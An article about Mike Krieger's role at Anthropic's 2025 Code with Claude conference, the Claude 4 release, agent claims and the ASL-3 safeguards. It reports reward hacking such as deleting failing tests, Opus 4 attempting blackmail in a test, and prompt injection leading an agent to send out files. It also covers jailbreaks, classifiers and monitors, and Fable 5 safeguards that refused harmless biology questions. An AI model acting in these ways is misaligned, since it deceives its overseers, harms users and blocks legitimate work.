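# Mike Krieger at Anthropic's Code with Claude 2025 and the launch of Claude 4

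## Krieger, the developer event and the Claude 4 release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, held its first developer conference, Code with Claude, on 22 May 2025 at The Midway in San Francisco, where the company is based. It released two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, at the opening keynote. Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, hosted the keynote. He introduced the event, presented the models and the new developer tools, interviewed chief executive Dario Amodei on stage and afterwards took questions from reporters.

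Anthropic, a young company founded by former OpenAI staff, launched Claude in March 2023, according to eNCA's *Anthropic touts improved Claude AI models*. By the time of the conference, its customers were mainly businesses and professionals, and its strongest products were models that write code.

### Krieger's route to Anthropic

Krieger co-founded the photo-sharing service Instagram with Kevin Systrom and was its chief technology officer. While he was there, Instagram reached a billion users and its engineering team grew to more than 450 people, according to an Anthropic press release cited by NBC Washington. He and Systrom later built Artifact, a personalised news app that used AI, and sold it to Yahoo. Krieger told the conference that Artifact had first exposed him to many of the technologies he now worked with.

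Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment on 15 May 2024, in a release covered by PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer*. His listed duties were product engineering, product management and product design, and did not include the research that produces the models. Anthropic had just launched its first iPhone app and Team, its first subscription plan for businesses, and it wanted Krieger to expand the business products and bring Claude to a wider public.

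Krieger took an early interest in the research. In his second week, he pushed for the public release of Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model that researchers had altered internally so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. By the conference, he had been in the job for a year, which he put at about three "AI years".

### What Anthropic released

Opus is the larger and more capable class of model, and Sonnet is the cheaper and faster one for everyday use. Anthropic had not updated Opus for some time, so Amodei reminded the audience what the name meant. Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7, which was only three months old. The speakers said "Claude 4 Opus" and "Claude 4 Sonnet", while the company's written material put the number last.

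Developers pay for the models by the token, a fragment of text. *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic's launch announcement, lists Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Sonnet 4 costs a fifth as much, at $3 and $15. Paying subscribers got both models, and free users got only Sonnet 4.

Both are "hybrid" models, which can answer at once or take additional computing time to reason first (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). Anthropic calls the slower mode extended thinking. Sonnet 3.7 already had both modes, but Claude 4 added the ability to use tools during extended thinking. For example, the model can run a web search partway through its reasoning and continue from the results. In *Live blog* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison thought this was "a really big deal" but also that Anthropic was catching up,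 since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models had worked that way for a couple of months.

Anthropic described Opus 4 as the world's best coding model. Its main evidence was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software engineering problems, which the models tackled with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Opus 4 solved 72.5% of the problems, while Sonnet 4, at a fifth of the price, solved 72.7%. Amodei conceded on stage that Sonnet matched Opus on some coding benchmarks, but argued that benchmarks did not fully reflect Opus's abilities. When Anthropic let each model make several attempts in parallel and used a separate scoring model to pick the best one, the scores rose to 79.4% for Opus and 80.2% for Sonnet. Comparisons with OpenAI were slightly uneven because OpenAI's scores came from a subset of 477 problems.

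The announcement also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. Claude Code reads a body of code, edits it and runs the tests. It had been a research preview that developers ran from a terminal, a text window for typing commands. On 22 May it became generally available, with trial extensions that displayed its edits inside two popular families of code editor, VS Code and JetBrains. Anthropic also released a development kit so that other companies could build agents on the same core.

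To give agents the access they need to data and software outside the model, Anthropic relied on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard it had released in November 2024. A company that wants AI models to reach its database or calendar sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the data or functions in a standard form. Any application that supports MCP can then connect to the server, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for each pairing of model and service. Amodei compared MCP to USB. He said it drew little reaction at first but became the common standard within three or four months, whereas earlier technical standards had taken years.

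The new feature in May was a connector that let developers attach MCP servers directly through Anthropic's API, the interface by which their own programs call Claude. Three more additions to the API came with it:

- a code execution tool, which let Claude write and run programs on Anthropic's servers;
- a Files API, for storing documents that Claude could use;
- longer prompt caching, which kept material that a developer sends repeatedly in store for up to an hour instead of five minutes, and so lowered the cost of long tasks.

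Anthropic also put Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, on the same day.

### The keynote in order

When Anthropic (2025) announced the conference on 3 April, it invited applications from "a select group of developers and founders". WIRED put attendance at about 500 and described Anthropic as a company of 1,300 people valued at $61.5 billion. Fortune put the valuation in the headline of its launch-day story, *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Goldman and Nolan, 2025).

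Microsoft and Google held their own annual developer conferences the same week, and on 21 May OpenAI announced an MCP feature for its API that Willison found similar to the one Anthropic presented the next day. The rivals were also partners to some extent. Krieger pointed out that Microsoft was building MCP into much of its infrastructure, and one of the morning's speakers came from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and review code.

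Krieger took the stage at about 9:30. He said he had joined Anthropic because its founders wanted AI systems that were powerful but also helpful and trustworthy, and he promised that AI agents would augment human creativity rather than replace it. Within a few minutes he handed over to Amodei, who told the room he was "not one to hype things up" and released both models on the spot. Amodei said Opus 4 had impressed the company's most senior engineers, and that he had for the first time mistaken an internal document written by Claude for a colleague's work. He said Sonnet 4 addressed complaints about Sonnet 3.7, which tended to do more than users asked and sometimes exploited loopholes to complete a task.

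Krieger returned at 9:39 and spoke for nearly twenty minutes, the longest stretch of product talk in the keynote. According to Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*, a transcript of the event, he gave Claude 4 three goals: to introduce new capabilities safely, to advance coding and agents, and to make Claude a "virtual collaborator". Anthropic uses that phrase for an agent that takes on work as a colleague would. He then made his case for agents, briefly discussed safety, and went through the new API features one at a time. He ended by asking developers to bring him their complaints about the API in person.

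Cat Wu, product manager for Claude Code, came on at 9:58 with the only long demonstration of the morning. Wu asked Claude Code, in a single request, to add tables to Excalidraw, an open-source whiteboard program whose users had been asking for the feature since 2022. The agent drew up a to-do list, explored the code, made its changes, wrote tests and revised its work until the tests passed. This took 90 minutes, which the audience saw sped up. Wu then had Claude Code open a pull request, which submits a proposed change for review, and update the documentation after a comment on GitHub. Wu estimated that the job would have taken days by hand. The finished table worked on stage, but Willison noticed that the pull request was in a private Anthropic repository and that nobody had submitted the code to Excalidraw. Excalidraw's maintainers had therefore not judged whether it was good enough to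 merge.

Michael Gerstenhaber, head of product for the API and platform, followed at 10:08. Much of his talk repeated Krieger's list of features, with examples of customers using them. He said the drug maker Novo Nordisk was using Claude to draft clinical study reports in under ten minutes, down from 15 weeks. He also said outside developers had built more than 3,000 MCP integrations.

Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, spoke next. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had begun offering both new models that morning. On Monday of that week, GitHub had announced a Copilot agent that works on tasks in the background. Rodriguez said it ran on Claude Sonnet because the model was strong at software engineering, problem solving and following instructions. Anthropic said GitHub would move the agent to Sonnet 4. The two companies also agreed to build Claude Code into GitHub's agent platform.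 GitHub's support was perhaps the most important endorsement of the day for Anthropic, since Microsoft, GitHub's owner, was OpenAI's principal backer and GitHub could easily have chosen an OpenAI model.

Krieger and Amodei talked for the last twenty minutes. Krieger asked Amodei what excited him most about the new models, and he named their ability to work alone for long periods, then cybersecurity and biomedical research. Krieger joked that he treated *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay on the good that powerful AI could do, as a product road map. Amodei replied that he had written it without knowing how to achieve what it described.

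Amodei expected a human developer to manage a fleet of agents, with people still needed for quality control. Asked whether making models bigger still improved them, he said gains continued from both pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which then shapes its skills and conduct. He predicted that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026, and Krieger said he believed it.

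Developers were advised to attempt things that do not quite work yet. Krieger gave the example of a founder who had spent two years trying to build a coding agent on one model after another. The product began to work only when Sonnet 3.7 came out. In closing, Amodei said that people make software when many thousands will use it, and that he did not know what would happen to developers or businesses once a custom program cost less than a dollar.

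The conversation was friendly, as one would expect when an executive interviews his own boss at a product launch. Krieger asked about Amodei's view that safety and capability can advance together, but he did not ask what might go wrong with the models they had just released. He ended by giving everyone in the room three months of Anthropic's most expensive personal plan.

The keynote ended at 10:43, 17 minutes before the finish time in the agenda (Anthropic, 2025). The rest of the day consisted of workshops on subjects such as writing prompts for agents and using MCP, and talks by customers including Netflix, Canva and Shopify.

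### The press briefing

Krieger and Amodei also met reporters at the event. WIRED reported that journalists were told not to ask about policy or regulation. The exclusion was notable because Anthropic campaigns on AI policy and had applied its own voluntary safety rules to a new model the same day.

The published answers dealt with the technology and its economic effects. Amodei told a TechCrunch reporter that AI models probably hallucinate, or present invented things as fact, less often than humans do, but in more surprising ways. He added that the comparison depended on how one measured hallucination, according to *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, BusinessGhana's reprint of the story. Krieger told journalists how much of Anthropic's own code now came from Claude Code, and *Anthropic's Claude AI gets smarter*, an Agence France-Presse report carried by Nukta, gives the figure.

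### Krieger's move to Anthropic Labs

Krieger continued to lead product for about eight months after the launch. In January 2026 Anthropic expanded Labs, an internal team that builds experimental products, and moved him there to work alongside Ben Mann. Ami Vora, who had joined the company at the end of 2025, took over the product organisation. In *Introducing Labs*, Anthropic credited MCP and Claude Code, by then a billion-dollar product, to the same way of working, in which small groups tinker with unfinished ideas and scale up the ones that succeed.

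Field (2026), in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*, reported the change for The Verge on 13 January. Krieger would co-lead Labs with Mann and report to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as a "member of technical staff". On paper this was a step down from the executive ranks, but Krieger has described it as his own choice. In a conference talk published as AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), he said that as chief product officer he used Claude for jobs like criticising his strategy documents, while other people were building things with it. He was also building on weekends, and decided that the time was too interesting to keep doing anything other than building.

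Anthropic held its next Code with Claude in San Francisco on 6 May 2026. Willison (2026), in *Live blog*, again covered the keynote in person, and this time Vora opened it as chief product officer.

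## What Krieger said the models could do as agents

Krieger joked in the keynote that the longest anyone at Anthropic had gone in a meeting without saying "agent" was 17 minutes. He then used the word for the rest of his talk without defining it, as Willison pointed out. In the workshops that followed, two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team defined agents as "models using tools in a loop", according to Lawrence Wu's *Summaries of Talks from Code with Claude Conference 2025*. That definition explains how an agent works, whereas "virtual collaborator" was a claim about what an agent could do for its user.

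Krieger explained the phrase better a few weeks later, in a June 2025 interview on *Lenny's Podcast*. Anthropic had replaced a "copy" button in the Claude app with an "export" button, and users complained that they couldn't find the copy function. Krieger wanted Claude to notice the complaints in the company's feedback channel and, within an hour, offer a pull request to change the button back. Eventually, it would also run an experiment to see whether the change had helped. He thought models could already spot such problems and probably suggest solutions, and he expected them to write the fixes too by the end of the year. He thought they were limited more by their access to the right information than by their ability to reason.

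### What an agent needs

He had made the same point on stage, saying that a capable model was not enough for work lasting several hours. His talk implied that an agent also has to keep going that long, reach information outside the model, remember what it has done and recover when something fails. The new API features dealt mainly with keeping agents running and giving them access to outside information.

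The MCP connector gave the models access to outside systems by letting Anthropic's API look up a remote server's tools, call them and manage the login. The API also offered web search for public information. The Files API let developers upload a document once instead of sending it with every request.

The code execution tool let Claude analyse a spreadsheet by calculation instead of estimating the answer from the text, and detect when its program had failed. Krieger said this let Claude do more hours of work. Willison called the tool the most exciting new feature, though he noted that ChatGPT already had an equivalent.

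Longer prompt caching mattered because an agent working in a loop sends the model its instructions and a growing record of its work at every step. Under the old five-minute limit, the cache could expire during a slow test or a coffee break. The one-hour cache lasted through such pauses, but it cost more, and developers still had to set it up themselves.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic advances with Claude 4, APIs, MCP highlight a move upstack* gives an example of the features working together. An agent could look up a project's tasks in the work-management service Asana through the MCP connector, read the relevant reports through the Files API, and assess progress with the code execution tool.

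Memory depended more on the model. In *Taking Claude to the Next Level*, a talk given the same day, Anthropic research product manager Crowfoot (2025) explained that an agent working for hours cannot keep every detail in its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, so it has to write down what matters. When developers gave Opus 4 access to files, it kept notes and returned to them. Anthropic tested this with the video game Pokémon, in which players train their creatures by fighting many battles. Earlier Claude models would decide to train but soon switch to something else. Opus 4 stuck to its plan and logged 64 battles, about 12 hours of play.

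Krieger's own example was the to-do list in Claude Code. He told Amodei that one of his "mind-blowing moments" with Claude 4 was watching the agent tick off finished items, add tasks as it identified them and cross out those that no longer mattered. This reminded him of how people manage their work.

As an example of recovery from errors, he cited a MacStories article he had read that morning. In the article, Claude was using an MCP server that stopped responding normally. The model reasoned that it had probably hit a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a service accepts, and tried another approach. This relied on the new ability to think between tool calls, since a model that plans everything in advance cannot react when a call fails partway through. This was one anecdote, and Krieger gave no figures for how often Claude recovered this way.

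By September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Krieger thought Claude 4 had been too passive, according to *Mike Krieger on building Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him. That is a substantial criticism of a product sold as a collaborator. Anthropic may have overcorrected, since Crowfoot had told developers that Claude 4 was much less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to do more than they asked, and that they should request extra initiative in the prompt if they wanted it.

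### Running time, task length and quality

The hours cited in claims about Opus 4 at the launch referred either to how long the model ran or to how long a task would take a person. Anthropic's announcement said that Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, had used Opus 4 for a demanding refactor (a reorganisation of existing code) that ran independently for seven hours. A Rakuten manager quoted by Fortune put it at "nearly seven hours". Amodei, by contrast, said on stage that customers had found Opus 4 could do tasks that take humans up to six or seven hours.

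The time an agent spends on a job is easy to confuse with the time a programmer would need for it, because the numbers are so similar. A slow agent could run for seven hours on a job that a programmer would finish in one, and a fast agent could do a day's work in ten minutes. Neither figure measures the quality of the work. On quality, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had shown "sustained performance" at Rakuten.

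Anthropic later gave a much lower figure for the length of task Opus 4 could handle. At a 2026 conference, Lance Martin, a member of its technical staff, showed a chart that put Opus 4 at 1.7 hours, measured by how long a task would take a person, according to AI Engineer. Amodei was not necessarily wrong, because he had said "up to" six or seven hours and was passing on customers' reports, presumably of their most impressive results. But 1.7 hours is probably the better guide to what an ordinary developer could have expected in May 2025.

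The same chart puts Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4.9 hours and Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at 12 hours. By Anthropic's own measure, then, its models passed the six or seven hours Amodei had mentioned less than a year after his remark. At the May 2026 conference, which Willison covered, Anthropic also described its earlier models more modestly than it had before, saying that they had worked for only minutes at a time a year earlier.

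Krieger had been more cautious before the launch. In December 2024, five months before Opus 4 arrived, he said that agents were at least a year away from working autonomously, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Krieger*. He expected people to get used to them as drivers had got used to Tesla's self-driving mode, keeping both hands on the wheel at first and later checking only occasionally. An agent would have to ask before doing anything potentially problematic, but not so often that it became a nuisance. Judging by Martin's chart, the December forecast was more accurate than the talk of seven-hour sessions.

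### The Excalidraw demonstration

Cat Wu's demonstration is the best test of the launch claims, because the audience could see both the request and the result. According to *From Cat Wu* (2026), a cleaned-up transcript, she asked the agent for tables with custom dimensions, resizing by dragging and Excalidraw's usual styling options. She had given it permission to edit files, run the tests and open pull requests, and it wrote hundreds of lines of code.

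The task ran for 90 minutes, but the time a person would have needed is a guess, because nobody had timed a programmer doing it. Krieger had introduced Wu by promising "complex multi-day tasks", and her own estimate was also in days. An engineer who already knew Excalidraw well might have needed much less time than one who had to learn how its other tools worked.

The agent's work passed its tests and an automated check for common coding errors. Wu then made a three-by-three table, moved it, resized it, changed its border and typed in a cell, all of which worked. But Claude had written the new tests itself, so they would miss any problem it had overlooked. Wu did not examine the code on stage, and a project's maintainers would want to know whether the feature could break something else or be hard to change later.

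Tests are also a weak guarantee because models sometimes engage in reward hacking, satisfying the measure of success without solving the problem. For example, a coding model may delete a failing test or hard-code the expected answer. Anthropic said in its announcement that both Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. Crowfoot reported a reduction of more than 80% on problems chosen because earlier models had cheated on them. She added that Anthropic did not consider the problem entirely solved, and that users who catch a model cheating feel they must check every line. There is no sign that Claude cheated in the Excalidraw demonstration, but passing tests could not rule it out.

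### What the benchmarks measured

The main launch benchmarks also used tests to judge the work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model edits a project's code and succeeds if the project's tests then pass. Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%, a difference of one problem. Opus 4 scored 43.2% on Terminal-bench, which gives an agent jobs to complete by typing commands in a terminal. Anthropic ran both benchmarks without extended thinking.

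The scores were good evidence that the models could fix well-defined problems, but they gave little evidence about whether an agent could stay on track all afternoon or write code a maintainer would want to keep. The lower Terminal-bench score also tempers the keynote's claim to the "world's best coding model", since it means the model failed more than half of those tasks.

SWE-bench scores kept rising. In May 2026, Anthropic's Alex Albert told that year's conference that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 87%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026). Krieger recalled on Lenny's Podcast that when the best score was about 50%, Amodei had predicted something like 90% by the end of 2025. Anthropic reported about 94% for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, a few months after that date.

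### "Augmenting, not replacing"

Krieger's other main claim was that agents would augment human creativity, "not replace" it. "The future isn't about AI doing human work," he told the audience. "It's about AI helping humans do superhuman work." His example was Instagram, whose small founding team had to make "very painful either/or decisions", such as whether to work on video or the core platform, he said in a passage of the keynote quoted by eNCA. With agents, he said, a start-up could pursue several projects at once, and Instagram's two to six engineers, who were supporting two kinds of phone, could have built prototypes in days instead of weeks.

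On this view, engineering time is a bottleneck that agents remove. Engineers spend less time typing code and more time assigning work to agents, while people still decide what to build and check that it is right. Amodei described a similar idea, with a developer managing a fleet of agents. Crowfoot presented Claude as a colleague who challenges an engineer's assumptions and called this "augmentation, not automation", but then went further and described a second mode that sounds a lot like automation, in which an engineer assigns Claude the whole job and it works without close supervision.

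Krieger told reporters at the launch that Claude Code now wrote over 70% of Anthropic's pull requests. He repeated the figure on Lenny's Podcast, qualifying it with "probably", and guessed that the share for Claude Code's own software was at least 95%. He said it still took an engineer's specialised skill to know what to ask the AI and how to divide a change between the parts of a program.

He also said that new engineers at Anthropic now got up to speed in two to three days instead of two to three weeks. In a workshop that Lawrence Wu summarised, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, said this was because newcomers began by asking Claude Code questions about the codebase that they might once have interrupted a colleague to ask. This is probably the clearest case of augmentation among Krieger's examples, since the new engineer learns faster and still does the job.

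The bottlenecks moved to other stages of the work. Krieger said on the podcast that Anthropic had to rebuild its merge queue, the line in which finished changes wait to join the shared code, because it could not handle so many pull requests. Deciding what to build also became a constraint. He had told Amodei on stage that time spent on road maps and getting teams to agree felt more painful now that the engineering was faster.

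### What people would keep

People were supposed to remain responsible for quality control, but the volume of code made that difficult almost immediately. The Claude Code team at first reviewed its agent's changes line by line. By June 2025, Krieger said, Claude was usually right and its pull requests were often too large for most people to review. The team therefore had a second Claude review the code, while people checked that the finished feature worked. Krieger said this had gone well so far, but he could imagine it ending with a codebase that neither people nor Claude could understand.

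An Anthropic researcher named Eric described a more careful version of this approach at the conference. His team had put a 22,000-line change written largely by Claude into use without reading all of it. They confined the change mostly to "leaf nodes", parts of the program that nothing else depends on, so that a mistake would do limited damage. They also designed tests with inputs and outputs that a person could check. The method is sensible, but it does not help much with the core of a program, where mistakes do more damage.

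Krieger returned to the problem in his 2026 conference talk, saying that large generated changes were hard for people to understand and that people still led the important reviews, according to AI Engineer. When he couldn't follow an explanation, he asked Claude to break it down. His practice had stayed fairly close to what he had promised in 2025, though people now needed Claude's help to check its work.

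He also expected people to keep strategy for themselves, yet he told the conference that AI could already give founders business advice as good as a veteran chief financial officer's. He did not back this up with a test, but he described his own experience on the podcast. For a year he had shown Claude his product strategy and received bland comments about things he had already considered. Then Opus 4, combined with Anthropic's research feature, suggested an idea that was new to him, and he used it immediately. Until the previous month he had doubted that a model could have an independent opinion.

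Krieger still made the final decision, and by 2026 he seemed more convinced that deciding was the hard part. In Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, he said Claude had rebuilt Burbn, the app he and Systrom turned into Instagram, in about two hours. Claude also added photo filters, which Burbn never had. But he and Systrom had made many small decisions while building the first Instagram by hand, and he worried that people who skip that process will make generic products.

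### The one-person company

Amodei was less reassuring than Krieger, telling reporters at the launch that AI systems would eventually do everything that humans do. If Amodei is right, the augmentation Krieger promised will be temporary, a limit Krieger did not mention.

The conflict was already visible on stage, when the two men agreed that a billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear in 2026. Such a company would greatly augment what its founder could do. Neither man mentioned that it would be hard to distinguish from replacement for the engineers, designers and salespeople the founder would otherwise have hired.

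They also did not say whether they meant a billion dollars in sales or in value, which makes the prediction easier to meet. InfoQ reported that in May 2026 Amodei repeated the prediction for that year and said two-person companies built with AI had already passed a billion dollars in valuation. He did not yet have an example with one employee. Investors can also value a company at far more than its business supports.

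Many of the most advanced programmers at the 2026 conference came partly to find out how close their jobs were to disappearing, according to Semafor's *Developers worry about job loss at Anthropic's conference* (2026).

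## The ASL-3 protections and what Krieger said about safety

Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds safeguards against people stealing the model or using it to build weapons of mass destruction. Sonnet 4 and earlier Claude models ran under a lighter baseline, ASL-2. Anthropic applied the new safeguards because its tests had not settled whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them.

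### The precautionary rule

The rule comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, a voluntary policy dating from September 2023. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The relevant threshold in May 2025 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

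To keep a new model under ASL-2, Anthropic has to show that the model is far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, the company must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which means applying ASL-3 and checking that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4. A model can therefore be placed under ASL-3 without anyone having shown that it is dangerous.

Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 but could not rule out ASL-3. Most of its tests can clear a model that scores low, but a high score shows only that the danger remains possible. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, an article for TIME, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

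Anthropic used ASL-3 partly because of the test results and partly because it had planned to in advance. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next top model would get the stronger safeguards even if it had not yet established a need for them. It wanted them working before they became necessary, and it expected the first version to need fixing. The use of ASL-3 is thus weaker evidence about Opus 4's abilities than it might seem. The company also said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the baseline safeguards were enough.

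### The novice trials

The most direct evidence came from an "uplift" trial, which measures how much better people perform with a model than without it. The Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report on the models' abilities and safety tests, describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not mask its abilities. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

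The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated each model's uplift by dividing its group's score by the control group's. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Anthropic also tested the models on two long virology tasks without human participants, giving them several attempts. A score below 0.5 would have cleared a model, and a score above 0.8 would have pointed towards ASL-3.

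| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Cleared | Of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift over control group | 1.70 | 2.53 | 2.8 or less | 5 or more |
| Virology task 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | below 0.5 | above 0.8 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.635 | 0.72 | below 0.5 | above 0.8 |

Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the line in the uplift trial. Anthropic judged the result too close to rely on, which seems right given the small groups. The control group's average was 25%, with a margin of 13 points either way. If that average had been 22%, the same score for Opus 4 would have put the uplift above 2.8. On the first virology task, Opus 4 passed the upper line. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who spent three days questioning the models, reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon.

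Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although the evidence was not clear-cut. The model's virology scores fell in the middle zone that called for more evaluation, and the uplift trial used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company based its decision on the results as a whole, in which Sonnet 4 was well behind Opus 4 and fairly close to Sonnet 3.7, whose uplift was 1.53. It planned more tests but did not expect them to change the decision.

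None of this showed that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and a written plan leaves out the difficulty of obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory version in which eight people followed basic protocols, and it saw no benefit from Claude. But people in both groups did surprisingly well, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). This suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts thought, although the sample was far too small to be conclusive.

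Uplift trials are still more informative than quizzes. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of relevant biology. Once models score that high, a test can no longer distinguish one that knows the textbook from one that could guide a beginner through the work.

Nearly all of Anthropic's own evidence was about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests itself and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level findings.

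### How the safeguards work

The deployment safeguards are meant to stop users from getting help with weapons from Claude. Building a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, so Anthropic expected a would-be attacker to need help repeatedly over a long period. It therefore focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across a whole forbidden subject.

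The main defence is a set of "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that scan what users send and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material as it appears. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts requests into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses. It had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

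Anthropic has other ways to catch what the classifiers miss. Offline monitors review conversations afterwards, so they can be slower and more accurate, but they cannot stop an answer that Claude has already given. Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty that pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks. Perrigo reported that the bounty had turned up one by launch day, and that Anthropic paid the finder $25,000 and then patched it.

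Anthropic aimed to fix new jailbreaks within days or weeks. One method is to have a language model write many variations on a successful attack and to train a classifier on them, so that it also blocks similar attempts. This works less well on attacks that differ a lot from the original. Organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked material can apply for exemptions, and Anthropic continues to monitor how they use those exemptions.

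The security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole them could run Claude on other machines without the classifiers and monitors. Anthropic described more than 100 new controls, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary.

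The more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are such large files that stealing them at a restricted speed would take a long time, giving Anthropic a chance to notice and block the transfer. In May 2025 this control was still preliminary, but Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make theft very difficult even for someone who had already broken into its systems.

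### What ASL-3 left out

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards to be narrow. It said in its announcement that they were not meant to address misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or requests for single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. They also had little to do with misalignment, the concern raised by a test in which Opus 4 attempted blackmail. Kaplan told TIME that even within biology, the company was targeting the worst cases, such as pandemics, and not every weapon that could kill people.

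The security standard covers criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The policy excludes them on the grounds that the model would not add much to what they can already do. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the risk that they could pass the stolen weights to others or lose control of them.

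Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard requires it to be secure against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, calls the change a minor revision. But the term covers any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, and those employees are the best placed to steal them. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for them.

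### The classifiers after Opus 4

In September 2025, Anthropic was still using the classifiers only on Opus 4 and its close successors. It rewrote the RSP in February 2026 but kept using such classifiers. It made them much broader for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026.

Fable 5 launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. When a classifier detected such a question, the system told the user and passed the question to a less capable model. Customers soon complained that the safeguards were stopping harmless requests, as Claburn (2026) reported for The Register in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude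 Fable 5*.

The company had expected this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic had now rewritten the classifiers' constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained them. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger a block. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

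Anthropic's reasoning had also changed since Opus 4. In 2025 it could not rule out that a model would help a novice build a weapon. In 2026 it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. That is a much stronger reason for blocking legitimate questions, although the blocks hinder biologists just as much.

### Krieger's own statements

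Krieger's remarks on safety at the conference were shorter and more general than the documents Anthropic published that day. He opened with a line about AI that is "powerful as well as helpful and trustworthy" and said his goal was to introduce new capabilities safely, but he did not explain in either remark how Anthropic would decide whether a capability was safe to release.

At 9:50 Krieger turned to what Willison logged as "Architectural Safety": making the models robust against exploitation, including prompt injection, and policies of "transparency by default". Sozai's transcript skips several minutes of the talk here, so Willison's brief note is the best record of what Krieger said.

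Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. An agent with access to a company's files might follow the hidden instructions and send those files to the attacker. The new connectors Krieger was launching increased the risk because they let Claude read more outside material and act on it. Willison bet that Anthropic had not completely solved the problem. He was right. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, published the following year, still lists prompt injection among the risks agents face.

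Willison did not record what the transparency policies were. Anthropic published a lot about Claude 4, but Fable 5 later launched with a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about AI development. The system card disclosed the safeguard, but users could not tell when it was affecting their answers. Goldman reported that the company apologised after an outcry and agreed to make the safeguard visible.

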